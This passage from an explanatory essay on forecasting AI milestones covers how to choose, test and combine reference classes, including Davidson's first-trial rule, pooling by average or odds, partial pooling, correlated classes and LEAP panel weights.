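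Yudkowsky doesn't believe that number. He argues only that the trend would bend upward, and he concedes that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data. METR estimates that Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. That fits his prediction of a bend, though it is far from an explosion.

### Whether the judgment is an inside view

Manheim's examples support the third step, that forecasters choose the class by judgment. When he wrote, a Tesla share cost $1,800. For 90% of the previous year it had cost between $200 and $1,000, so its past prices were a poor guide. Someone who thinks of share prices as random walks will instead look at the size of past price movements, or at the movements implied by options prices. Manheim says he used options prices in a forecasting tournament and did far better on those questions than superforecasters who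 had built their own models from historical data. He concludes that a forecaster's model of the world determines which classes make sense.

Choosing a reference class takes judgment, but that doesn't make it the kind of inside view that misled Kahneman's textbook team. Seymour Fox used expert judgment when he chose other curriculum teams as the comparison, but he did not have to imagine how his own team's work would go. In one experiment, people who planned where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who only gave a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before, on average. Someone who uses last year's shopping as the reference class has to judge that the two years are alike, but that judgment leaves much less room for optimism than a detailed plan does.

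Hanson told Yudkowsky that inside and outside views lie on a continuum, and that what matters is how well grounded their abstractions are. The forecaster Linch Zhang argued similarly, in reply to Kokotajlo's post on the phrase "outside view", that even treating 2021 as another year like 2011 to 2020 is a judgment call, though a much easier one than choosing a class for AGI. Zhang also doubted that reference classes are more open to motivated reasoning than other methods.

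The history of one well-known inside view supports Zhang. In 2020, Cotra forecast AGI by estimating how much computation it would need, partly from the human brain, and when developers could afford that much. Her central date was in the 2050s, which now looks about twenty years too late, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026). She also had to estimate how quickly better algorithms would reduce the computation required. Her main source was the OpenAI analysis of image recognition that Davidson also used, which measured how quickly the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 system, had fallen. She lowered that rate because she expected faster progress on a narrow test than toward AGI.

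Progress at the frontier was faster, because matching AlexNet was an easy task with few gains left to find. Better algorithms made training about three times as efficient each year, while Cotra had assumed 1.3 times. Over ten years, that difference compounds to a factor of about 4,000. Alexander thinks correcting this rate alone would have brought her forecast close to current estimates. A causal model needs numbers, and many of them come from reference classes. If every outside view counts as an inside view because someone had to choose a class, then most inside views should count as outside views because they use such numbers.

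A reference class chosen by judgment can still be a useful check, provided its errors differ from those of the forecaster's model. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends Davidson's method because detailed models of AI progress may all make the same mistake. Armstrong adds that outside views are especially good at exposing human biases, even when the predicted events have nothing else in common, because similar minds made the predictions.

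### If AI has no reference class

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that human extinction caused by AI has no reference class because it is "an event like no other", though they add that uniqueness is a matter of degree. They quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who wrote that a Greek exit from the euro looked unique in 2015 but could be grouped with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions. They allow that such classes may help in geopolitics, but they think animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents provide no evidence about whether people can build superintelligent AI or will lose control of it.

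They conclude that a state restricting people's freedom owes them an explanation, and that a probability with no record or theory behind it doesn't provide one. They don't object to researchers or companies making such forecasts. The claim therefore supports distrusting precise numbers, including low ones, and putting wider ranges around any estimate.

The claim that AGI resembles no earlier technology doesn't by itself support a late date for AGI. A forecaster who rejects Davidson's 2.6% chance of AGI by 2036 on that ground has lost a reason for expecting 2.6% rather than 26%. Planning as though AGI were far away is also a forecast, and if the only reason for it is that AGI hasn't arrived yet, its reference class is the years without AGI. People who treat doubt about a forecast as a reason to believe that everything will stay normal commit what Alexander calls the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy.

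The claim that AI is unlike everything before it doesn't support an early date either. If it is true, past trends may break, but they could break downward as well as upward. Yudkowsky expects an upward break because of his argument about AI improving itself, and he would need that argument even if everyone agreed that AI was unique. Narayanan and Kapoor also have separate grounds for suspecting that forecasters overestimate the risk of extinction, such as the chance that people already worried about AI are more likely to take up forecasting.

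The claim is also weaker for some milestones than for others. Forecasts of month-long software tasks can use METR's series, and forecasts of AGI can at least use the record of other ambitious research goals. The past cases available for forecasting extinction are less similar to it than those for the other two milestones.

### Classes fixed in advance and classes picked to fit

Yudkowsky's most serious charge is that people search for a class that supports what they already believe and then present the result as the outside view. This is easy when there are many small classes. Suppose a forecaster can pick from twenty independent classes of ten cases each, and the event's true rate is 20% in every class. There is a 90% chance that in at least one class the event never happened, and a 49% chance that in at least one it happened half the time or more. The forecaster can therefore often find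 support for calling the event rare or for calling it common, without misreporting any figures.

Someone who fixes the class before looking at the outcomes can't do this. British transport guidance puts a guided bus on tracks in the rail class before anyone knows what the scheme will cost, so its promoter can't choose a class with smaller overruns. AI forecasters have no such guidance, but they can test a class in other ways:

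- Write down the rule for membership, then ask someone who disagrees with the forecast to list the members. The 0% success rate in taw's class depends on whether it includes people who expected steam power to transform the world.
- List the past events without the class's name. Yudkowsky proposed this and thought that the invention of farming, described plainly, implied little about self-improving AI.
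- Ask whether learning more about one member would change the estimate for the others, as Armstrong did with the industrial revolution.
- Apply the same rule at an earlier date, to a question that has since resolved.
- Ask whether you would have kept the class if it had given the opposite answer.

Hanson's class passes some of these tests. He published an analysis of growth eras in 1998, ten years before he debated Yudkowsky, so he didn't invent the class to win the argument. But the class does poorly on Armstrong's test, and it has too few members for a useful check of how well it would have forecast from an earlier date. Extending METR's series from 2024 does better, at least for forecasts a few months ahead, because a forecaster can hide the latest scores and try to predict them.

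A class can also pass every test and have little to do with AI. Anyone can list notable mathematical conjectures by a fixed rule and check how long they stayed open, but Davidson trusted this class least.

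## Combining several reference classes

A forecaster who has tested several reference classes and still can't pick one can use more than one. Classes are easy to find, since according to *Multitudinous outside views*, asking a dozen AI researchers would probably produce at least a dozen more. Combining the classes' forecasts into one number is harder, and the methods for doing so make different assumptions about why the forecasts disagree.

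### Comparing the classes first

In an interview excerpted by Conversable Economist, Kahneman guessed that Flyvbjerg would advise picking more than one reference class, looking at the statistics for each, and thinking harder if they disagree. If they agree, the answer is probably about right.

*Base Rates and Reference Classes*, a textbook chapter, gives an example in which different reference classes produce similar forecasts. In November 2021 it asked whether Joe Biden would still be president three years later. Of 58 presidential terms, 49 had run their full length, or 84%. Excluding the five terms that ended earlier than the point Biden had already reached, the figure is 49 out of 53, or 92%. An actuarial table gave a man of his age an 85% chance of surviving the rest of the term. However, the first two estimates could hardly have differed much, because they use nearly the same presidents.

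When reference classes for AI disagree, they often turn out to describe different events. Averaging a date based on electricity's 40-year lag with one based on METR's 3.6-month doubling time, for example, would give a date that forecasts neither event.

For classes that do describe the same event, Davidson recommends listing those that seem relevant, working out which first-trial probability each one supports, and weighting the classes by relevance. He illustrates this with made-up numbers. If researchers solve a quarter of hard computer science problems within 20 years, AGI's first-trial probability should be about 1/60. If technologies that automate a wide range of tasks appear less than once a century, it should be below 1/100. If research fields quite often reach ambitious goals within a few decades, it should be above 1/1000.

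The first of these figures contradicts the second. Davidson imagines a forecaster who gives the computer science class little weight because AGI is more like a large collection of hard problems than any one of them. The answer then falls between 1/1000 and 1/100. The data for the three classes can't determine how much weight each should get, so the forecaster has to judge what AGI is.

Sometimes the data can help set the weights. *Combining forecasts* tries to predict whether the autobiography *Will* would be among Amazon's three best-selling nonfiction books the following week. It had ranked first the week before and seventh the week before that. The forecaster had six weeks of sales rankings and four possible reference classes.

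| Books that had been | Stayed in or returned to the top three | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| In the top three | 5 of 15 | 33% |
| Number one | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| In the top three, and in the top eight a week earlier | 1 of 4 | 25% |
| Number one, and in the top eight a week earlier | 1 of 2 | 50% |

A class's rate can differ from the book's true chance because the class differs from the book or because the sample is small. The forecaster estimated a variance for each kind of error, added the two, and weighted each class by one divided by the total. For the broadest class, the total was 0.010 for dissimilarity plus 0.016 for sample size. For the narrowest, which matched the book most closely, it was 0.005 plus 0.25. The broadest class therefore got about ten times the weight of the narrowest. The forecaster also raised the broadest class's rate by ten points, because a number one book should do better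 than a typical top-three book, and arrived at 34%.

This method assumes that the errors are independent and that the forecaster can put a number on how dissimilar a class is. It also can't add a class that nobody thought of. A colleague noticed that autobiographies often stay near the top for a while and that readers especially liked this one. The colleague gave a probability well above 50% and was right.

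### Averaging probabilities or averaging odds

Pooling combines several probabilities for one event into a single probability. The simplest rule is to average them. Another is to take the geometric mean of the odds. The forecaster converts each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the n odds together, takes the nth root, and converts the result back to a probability.

Davidson's formula, applied at the end of 2020, gives chances of AGI by 2036 of 4.2%, 6.4% and 12.4% for first-trial probabilities of 1/300, 1/170 and 1/50. The plain average is 7.7%. The geometric mean of the odds (0.044, 0.068 and 0.142) is 0.075, which is a probability of 7.0%, so the two rules barely differ. They differ more if we add an invented forecast of 60% from someone who extends a benchmark trend, which raises the plain average to about 21% and the geometric result to about 14%. If we also add the 0% from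 taw's class of failed beliefs in a new world, the plain average falls to about 17% and the geometric result falls to 0%.

| Forecasts pooled | Plain average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2%, 6.4%, 12.4% | 7.7% | 7.0% |
| The same and 60% | 21% | 14% |
| The same, 60% and 0% | 17% | 0% |

So the pooling rule matters most when the classes disagree. The last row shows that with the geometric mean, a single class with no successes overrides all the others. A forecaster who uses it should never enter a raw 0% or 100% from a small class. The plain average has the opposite weakness, since it barely changes when a low estimate becomes much lower. If one class gives 10% and another 0.1%, the average is about 5%, and it would still be about 5% if the second gave 0.001%.

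*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the plain average. In one of its examples, a person who knows nothing about a subject hears a probability of 10% from one expert and 1% from another, without knowing which to trust. The plain average is 5.5%, and the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%. The plain average is correct if exactly one expert is right and each is equally likely to be the one. The geometric mean makes more sense if both experts have some of the relevant information.

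The geometric mean also gives the same result whether we update on new evidence before or after averaging. Suppose everyone agrees that a new result is four times as likely if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't. If we update the four forecasts in the second row and then take the plain average, we get 40%, but if we average first and then update, we get 51%. With the geometric mean, we get 39% either way.

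The plain average gives two answers because the first calculation leaves out a step. The forecaster who said 60% gave the new result a higher probability than the others did, so that forecast should have gained weight when the result appeared. With this correction, the plain average gives 51% in either order.

Epoch AI used both pooling rules in a review of forecasts of transformative AI. It treated five explicit models as competing sets of assumptions and combined them with an arithmetic mean, weighted by how much its staff trusted each model. For forecasts by groups and individuals who had already considered many kinds of evidence, it used the geometric mean of odds. It concluded that the combined dates depended even more on the pooling rule than on the weights.

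For the chance of transformative AI by 2050, however, the weights mattered more. The five models gave between 8% and 47%. With the staff's average weights, the arithmetic mean is 29% and the geometric mean of odds gives 24%. With each staff member's own weights, the arithmetic mean ranges from 16% to 41%. Most of this range comes from the weight on Cotra's 2020 model, which one person set at 0.14 and another at 0.83.

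Forecasts of dates need a different calculation. Suppose one class gives 2028 to 2032 as a 70% interval for a milestone and another gives 2040 to 2060. Averaging the endpoints gives 2034 to 2046, but the first half of that period lies outside both intervals. In *Combining Forecasts (Part 2)*, Steinhardt and Jagadeesan recommend treating each interval as a probability distribution and mixing the distributions. The variance of the mixture is the average of the separate variances plus the variance of the midpoints. Here that is 52 plus 100, so the standard deviation is about 12 years and the combined interval is 2028 to 2052. Disagreement between the classes therefore widens the combined interval.

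### Weighting whole rules and updating the weights

A forecaster can also give weights to complete forecasting rules and update the weights according to how well each rule predicts. For example, three versions of Davidson's rule, with first-trial probabilities of 1/50, 1/300 and 1/1000, could start with equal weights in 1956. A rule with first-trial probability 1/N gives 70 straight failures a probability of (N − 1)/(N − 1 + 70). To get the weights at the end of 2026, the forecaster multiplies each starting weight by this probability and rescales the results to add up to one.

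| First-trial probability | Chance it gave to 70 failures | Weight in 1956 | Weight at the end of 2026 | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 41% | 33% | 19% | 7.8% |
| 1/300 | 81% | 33% | 38% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 93% | 33% | 43% | 0.9% |

The chance of AGI by 2036 is 3.8% with equal weights and 2.9% with the updated weights. Updating the weights does not penalize the optimistic rule twice, even though that rule's own forecast already falls after each failure. A forecaster who gave the three rules equal weights in 1956 would have put the chance of AGI at 28.1% by the end of 2026 and 30.2% by the end of 2036. Dividing the 2.1-point difference by the 71.9% chance that AGI would not have arrived by the end of 2026 gives 2.9%, so keeping equal weights now would contradict the 1956 forecast.

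Davidson applies the same method to the possibility that AGI is impossible, which he treats as a rule that always gives a zero chance. Suppose this rule starts with a weight of 20%. After 64 years of failure, its weight rises only to 23% if the remaining weight is on a first-trial probability of 1/300, but to 67% if the remaining weight is on 1/10. Davidson thinks the jump to 67% is implausible and takes it as a strong reason to avoid first-trial probabilities as high as 1/10.

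The method can be misused by adding a rule late. Suppose a forecaster in 2026 adds a fourth rule, based on a benchmark trend, that gives AGI no chance before 2027 and a 60% chance by 2036. If all four rules start with equal weights, the trend rule's weight rises from 25% to 32%, because it gave each of the 70 past failures a probability of 100%. The combined forecast rises from 18% to 21%. But the rule's inventor already knew about those failures, so they aren't evidence for it. The forecaster should choose the rule's 2026 weight directly and update it only on what happens afterwards.

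The absence of AGI so far also provides very little evidence, so a forecaster can update on how accurate the same rules or people have been on other questions. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and AI company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd thinks someone who read the leaders' "six months" as six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

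Updating on records like these can move the weights very quickly. The outcomes of the four AI questions in the 2022 tournament favored the experts' view over the superforecasters' by between 4 to 1 and 65 to 1. Someone who began with equal weights would now give the experts between 80% and 98% of the weight. But both groups gave all four outcomes less than even odds, so the update favors the better of two forecasts that were too low.

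A comment on *Model Combination and Adjustment*, a LessWrong post about using many outside views, explains that standard Bayesian averaging allows for doubt about which model is right but assumes that exactly one of them is. As data accumulate, nearly all the weight goes to the least bad model, even if a mixture of two would predict better. The comment cites research in which averaging over mixtures of models did better in tests than averaging over single models. A forecaster who can't do this can still cap the weight of any one model.

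### Partial pooling

The methods so far combine forecasts without changing them. Partial pooling changes the rate of a narrow class by moving it toward the broad class's rate, and moves it further when the narrow class has less data. The forecaster decides that the broad rate is worth K imaginary cases and adds them to the real ones:

estimate = (successes + K × broad rate) / (cases + K).

Suppose two of four close cases succeeded and the broad rate is 10%. If the broad rate counts as ten cases, the forecaster adds one imaginary success and nine imaginary failures, and the estimate is 3/14, or 21%. If it counts as two cases, the estimate is 2.2/6, or 37%. With 40 close cases and 20 successes, the same two settings give 42% and 48%, so the number of cases assigned to the broad rate matters much less.

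Davidson's rule is a special case. A first-trial probability of 1/300 with one virtual success is equivalent to 300 imaginary years with one success. Adding AI's record of 70 years without success gives a 1/370 chance for the coming year. With half a virtual success, the broad rate counts as only 150 imaginary years, and the chance falls to 0.5/220, or 1/440. *Base Rates and Reference Classes* cites Davidson's report as a good example of using a higher-level class to supply the starting rate.

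The right K depends on how much the rates of narrow classes vary within the broad one. If the broad rate is 10%, setting K to ten implies that narrow rates typically differ from it by about nine points, and setting it to two implies about 17 points. Someone with records for many narrow classes can estimate this spread. AI forecasters seldom have such records, so they usually choose K by judging how unusual AI is.

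The choice of reference class can matter a lot even when the records are good. To estimate the chance that Biden would die in office, Steinhardt (2022, *Lecture 9*) widened the class from American presidents to the leaders of several countries. Eight American presidents have died in office in 233 years, or 3.4% a year, but none since 1970. The rates for Canada and Britain are 1.7% and 1.8% a year. Over a four-year term, the full American record gives a 13% chance, the record since 1970 gives 0%, and the British rate gives 7%. If we treat the British rate as 50 years of evidence and add the 52 American years without a death, we get 0.9% a year, or 3.5% for the term.

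The choice of K also explains the gap between the 7% and 80% chances, given earlier, that someone settles P versus NP by the end of 2030. The 7% comes from counting the old rate for prize problems as 170 problem-years of evidence, and the 80% comes from ignoring that rate and using only the two solutions from 2026. Counting the old rate as 17 problem-years, a tenth of a virtual success, gives 30%. A forecaster who thinks AI has changed mathematics permanently should choose a small K, but the two solutions alone can't show that it has.

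Partial pooling also requires a single parent class, and when classes overlap there are several to choose from. Only two of the chemical plants in the earlier example were olefin plants with a new technology, and one of them was late. With K set to ten, pooling them toward all olefin plants gives a 17% chance of a long delay, while pooling them toward all plants with a new technology gives 58%. Partial pooling reduces the noise in a small class, but the manager still has to choose between grouping plants by product and grouping them by whether their technology is new.

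### Narrow trends with broad starting points and error bars

A forecaster can use a broad class and a narrow one for different parts of the forecast instead of averaging them. For example, the forecaster can start from the broad class's rate and then adjust it with details of the case. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes evidence for this order from the team that won a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency between 2011 and 2015. The team gave some participants an hour of training and asked them to tag their explanations with the principles they had used. Using comparison classes was the only principle with a significant positive link to accuracy.

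The tournament's questions were mostly about geopolitics and less than a year ahead, so they don't test the method on AGI. Philip Tetlock, who ran the winning team with Barbara Mellers, still advises forecasters to start with the outside view and then adjust. *Model Combination and Adjustment* recommends combining several reference classes first, then adjusting the result. Its example is a diner who picks a restaurant using reviews, a friend's opinion and past experience, then eats a fruit that makes sour food taste sweet for an hour. None of the classes includes that fact, so the diner should adjust the forecast.

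The other version takes the trend from the narrow class and the error bars from the broad one, as Farmer and Lafond did for solar panels. In the technologies they studied, yearly shocks were about three quarters as large as the average yearly improvement. If METR's time horizons behave the same way, and we use seven years of history and assume independent shocks, the typical error in the September 2027 date for month-long software tasks is about eight months, giving a range of roughly January 2027 to May 2028. For a milestone ten doublings away, which the trend puts in November 2029, the typical error is about 19 months.

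This range assumes that the future resembles the period behind the trend, apart from ordinary shocks. *Model Combination and Adjustment* gives a case where it didn't. For decades, and through several kinds of hardware, computers had done a single sequence of calculations faster and faster. Someone extending that trend would have expected it to continue. But engineers could no longer cut the energy used per calculation as fast as they sped up the chips, and the resulting heat broke the trend in 2004. In a comment, a researcher who had studied the industry's planning reports adds that they described the obstacles accurately years earlier. But the reports' targets for chip speed stayed far too high until the 2007 edition.

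### Counting the same class twice

All of these methods go wrong if two of the classes are really the same class. In the bestseller example, every number one book was also a top-three book, so the forecaster reduced the weight on number one books and the forecast rose from 34% to 36%. The effect can be much larger in AI forecasting. The plain average of the earlier pool of four rises from 21% to 29% if the forecaster adds a second benchmark trend that also gives 60%, although that trend may contain almost no new information.

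Steinhardt and Jagadeesan give a formula for the best weights when errors are correlated. Suppose the five estimates are equally noisy, the two trends' errors have a correlation of 0.9, and the other errors are independent. Each trend should then get about half as much weight as each of the other classes, and the average returns to 21%. The formula can also produce negative weights. If a noisy estimate shares most of its error with a precise one and is much higher, both are probably too high, so the best combined estimate lies below both. Steinhardt and Jagadeesan call this odd. Nobody knows the correlations for AI well enough to rely on the formula.

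The pool of four had a less obvious duplicate. The 4.2% and the 12.4% are Davidson's conservative and optimistic estimates for the same class, the goals of serious research fields, so that class had half the weight. If we average those two first and then pool the three classes, the plain average rises from 21% to 25%.

Narrow evidence about AI is especially prone to this problem. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wanted to forecast when an AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They had relied on METR's time horizons, and they added how much AI speeds up engineers at these companies and how much revenue the companies earn. The added measures help because it is unclear what time horizon, if any, such an AI would need. But the three measures are not independent, since a better model from one laboratory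 can raise all of them in the same month.

A forecaster can also count one fact twice within a single class. Davidson warns about this when choosing between years and researcher-years as the unit of trial. If a forecaster picked a high first-trial probability because they expected AI research to grow quickly, using researcher-years would count that growth twice.

### LEAP's impact scale as a set of weights

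Forecasters can also ask experts for the weights. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, using the statistician Nate Silver's scale, which ranks technologies by their broad effects. Each level corresponds to a reference class of past technologies. These are the average probabilities from April and May 2026.

| Level | Example | Experts | Superforecasters |
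|---|---|---|---|
| Technology of the epoch | The rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |
| Technology of the millennium | Agriculture | 24% | 23% |
| Technology of the century | Electricity | 35% | 34% |
| Technology of the decade, or lower | Credit cards | 30% | 34.5% |

The panel had answered the same question nine months earlier. Among people who answered both times, the average level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, on a scale where electricity is 8 and agriculture is 9. The level superforecasters most often chose as most likely changed from "technology of the decade" in 2025 to "technology of the century" in 2026.

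These weights did not come from how often such technologies appear. If we take the labels literally, a technology of the century arrives once every 100 years, so the chance of one in the 14 years to 2040 is about 13%. The experts gave 70% to that level or higher. For a technology of the millennium the chance is 1.4%, and the experts gave 35% to that level or higher. Part of the gap is reasonable, because AI already exists and is an obvious candidate. But a forecaster who updates the panel's weights on evidence of AI's promise will probably count that evidence twice.

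The scale also measures the size of a technology's impact, not its speed. In 1900, 18 years after Edison's first station opened, electricity had barely affected productivity. The year 2040 will be 18 years after ChatGPT's release, so a panelist who expects AI to match electricity's impact by then expects it to spread much faster than electricity did. The 35% therefore can't serve as the weight on electricity's 40-year lag.

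Readers should also check what a panel question asked. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected its account of one question, which had asked panelists to predict the panel's later judgment. The probability a panelist gives to most of the panel choosing an answer can differ from the probability they give to the answer itself.

### A procedure and a sensitivity table

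The methods fit together in this order:

1. State the milestone, the deadline and who will decide whether it has happened.
2. List classes, including some from people who disagree with you, and drop any that describe a different event.
3. Convert each class's record into a probability for the same period.
4. Merge classes that share most of their cases or causes, and use partial pooling for those with few cases.
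5. Write down the weights before calculating the answer, and update them only on outcomes that came after you chose the rules.
6. Pool the forecasts with both rules, then change one input at a time.

For AGI by the end of 2036, we could give three quarters of the weight to the broad forecast of 2.9% from the three versions of Davidson's rule, and one quarter to the invented narrow forecast of 60%. No benchmark measures AGI, so any narrow forecast is a guess, and some people who rely on narrow evidence would give a higher one. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues forecast that an AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down.

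| Input changed | Plain average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 7.3% |
| Weight on the trend is 10% | 8.6% | 4.2% |
| Weight on the trend is 50% | 31% | 17% |
| The trend gives 40% | 12% | 6.1% |
| The trend gives 80% | 22% | 9.2% |
| First-trial probability is 1/1000 only | 16% | 3.2% |
| First-trial probability is 1/50 only | 21% | 15% |
| A second, near-identical trend counts as a new class | 26% | 12% |

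Davidson's own results depend mostly on the first-trial probability, but it has little effect on a plain average that includes a trend. Changing it twentyfold moves the plain average by five percentage points and the geometric mean from 3.2% to 15%. A forecaster who uses the plain average should therefore focus on whether the trend measures anything like AGI and how much weight it deserves, while one who uses the geometric mean also needs a better count of how often research fields reach their goals.

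LEAP offers a rough comparison. Its median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if they do, a 25% chance that they will agree by 2039. Multiplying the two gives 20%. LEAP defines AGI as a system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at up to five times the human cost. The 20% is closer to the plain average in the first row than to the geometric mean, but it is a forecast of the panel's opinion, for a date three years later and a milestone easier than Davidson's.
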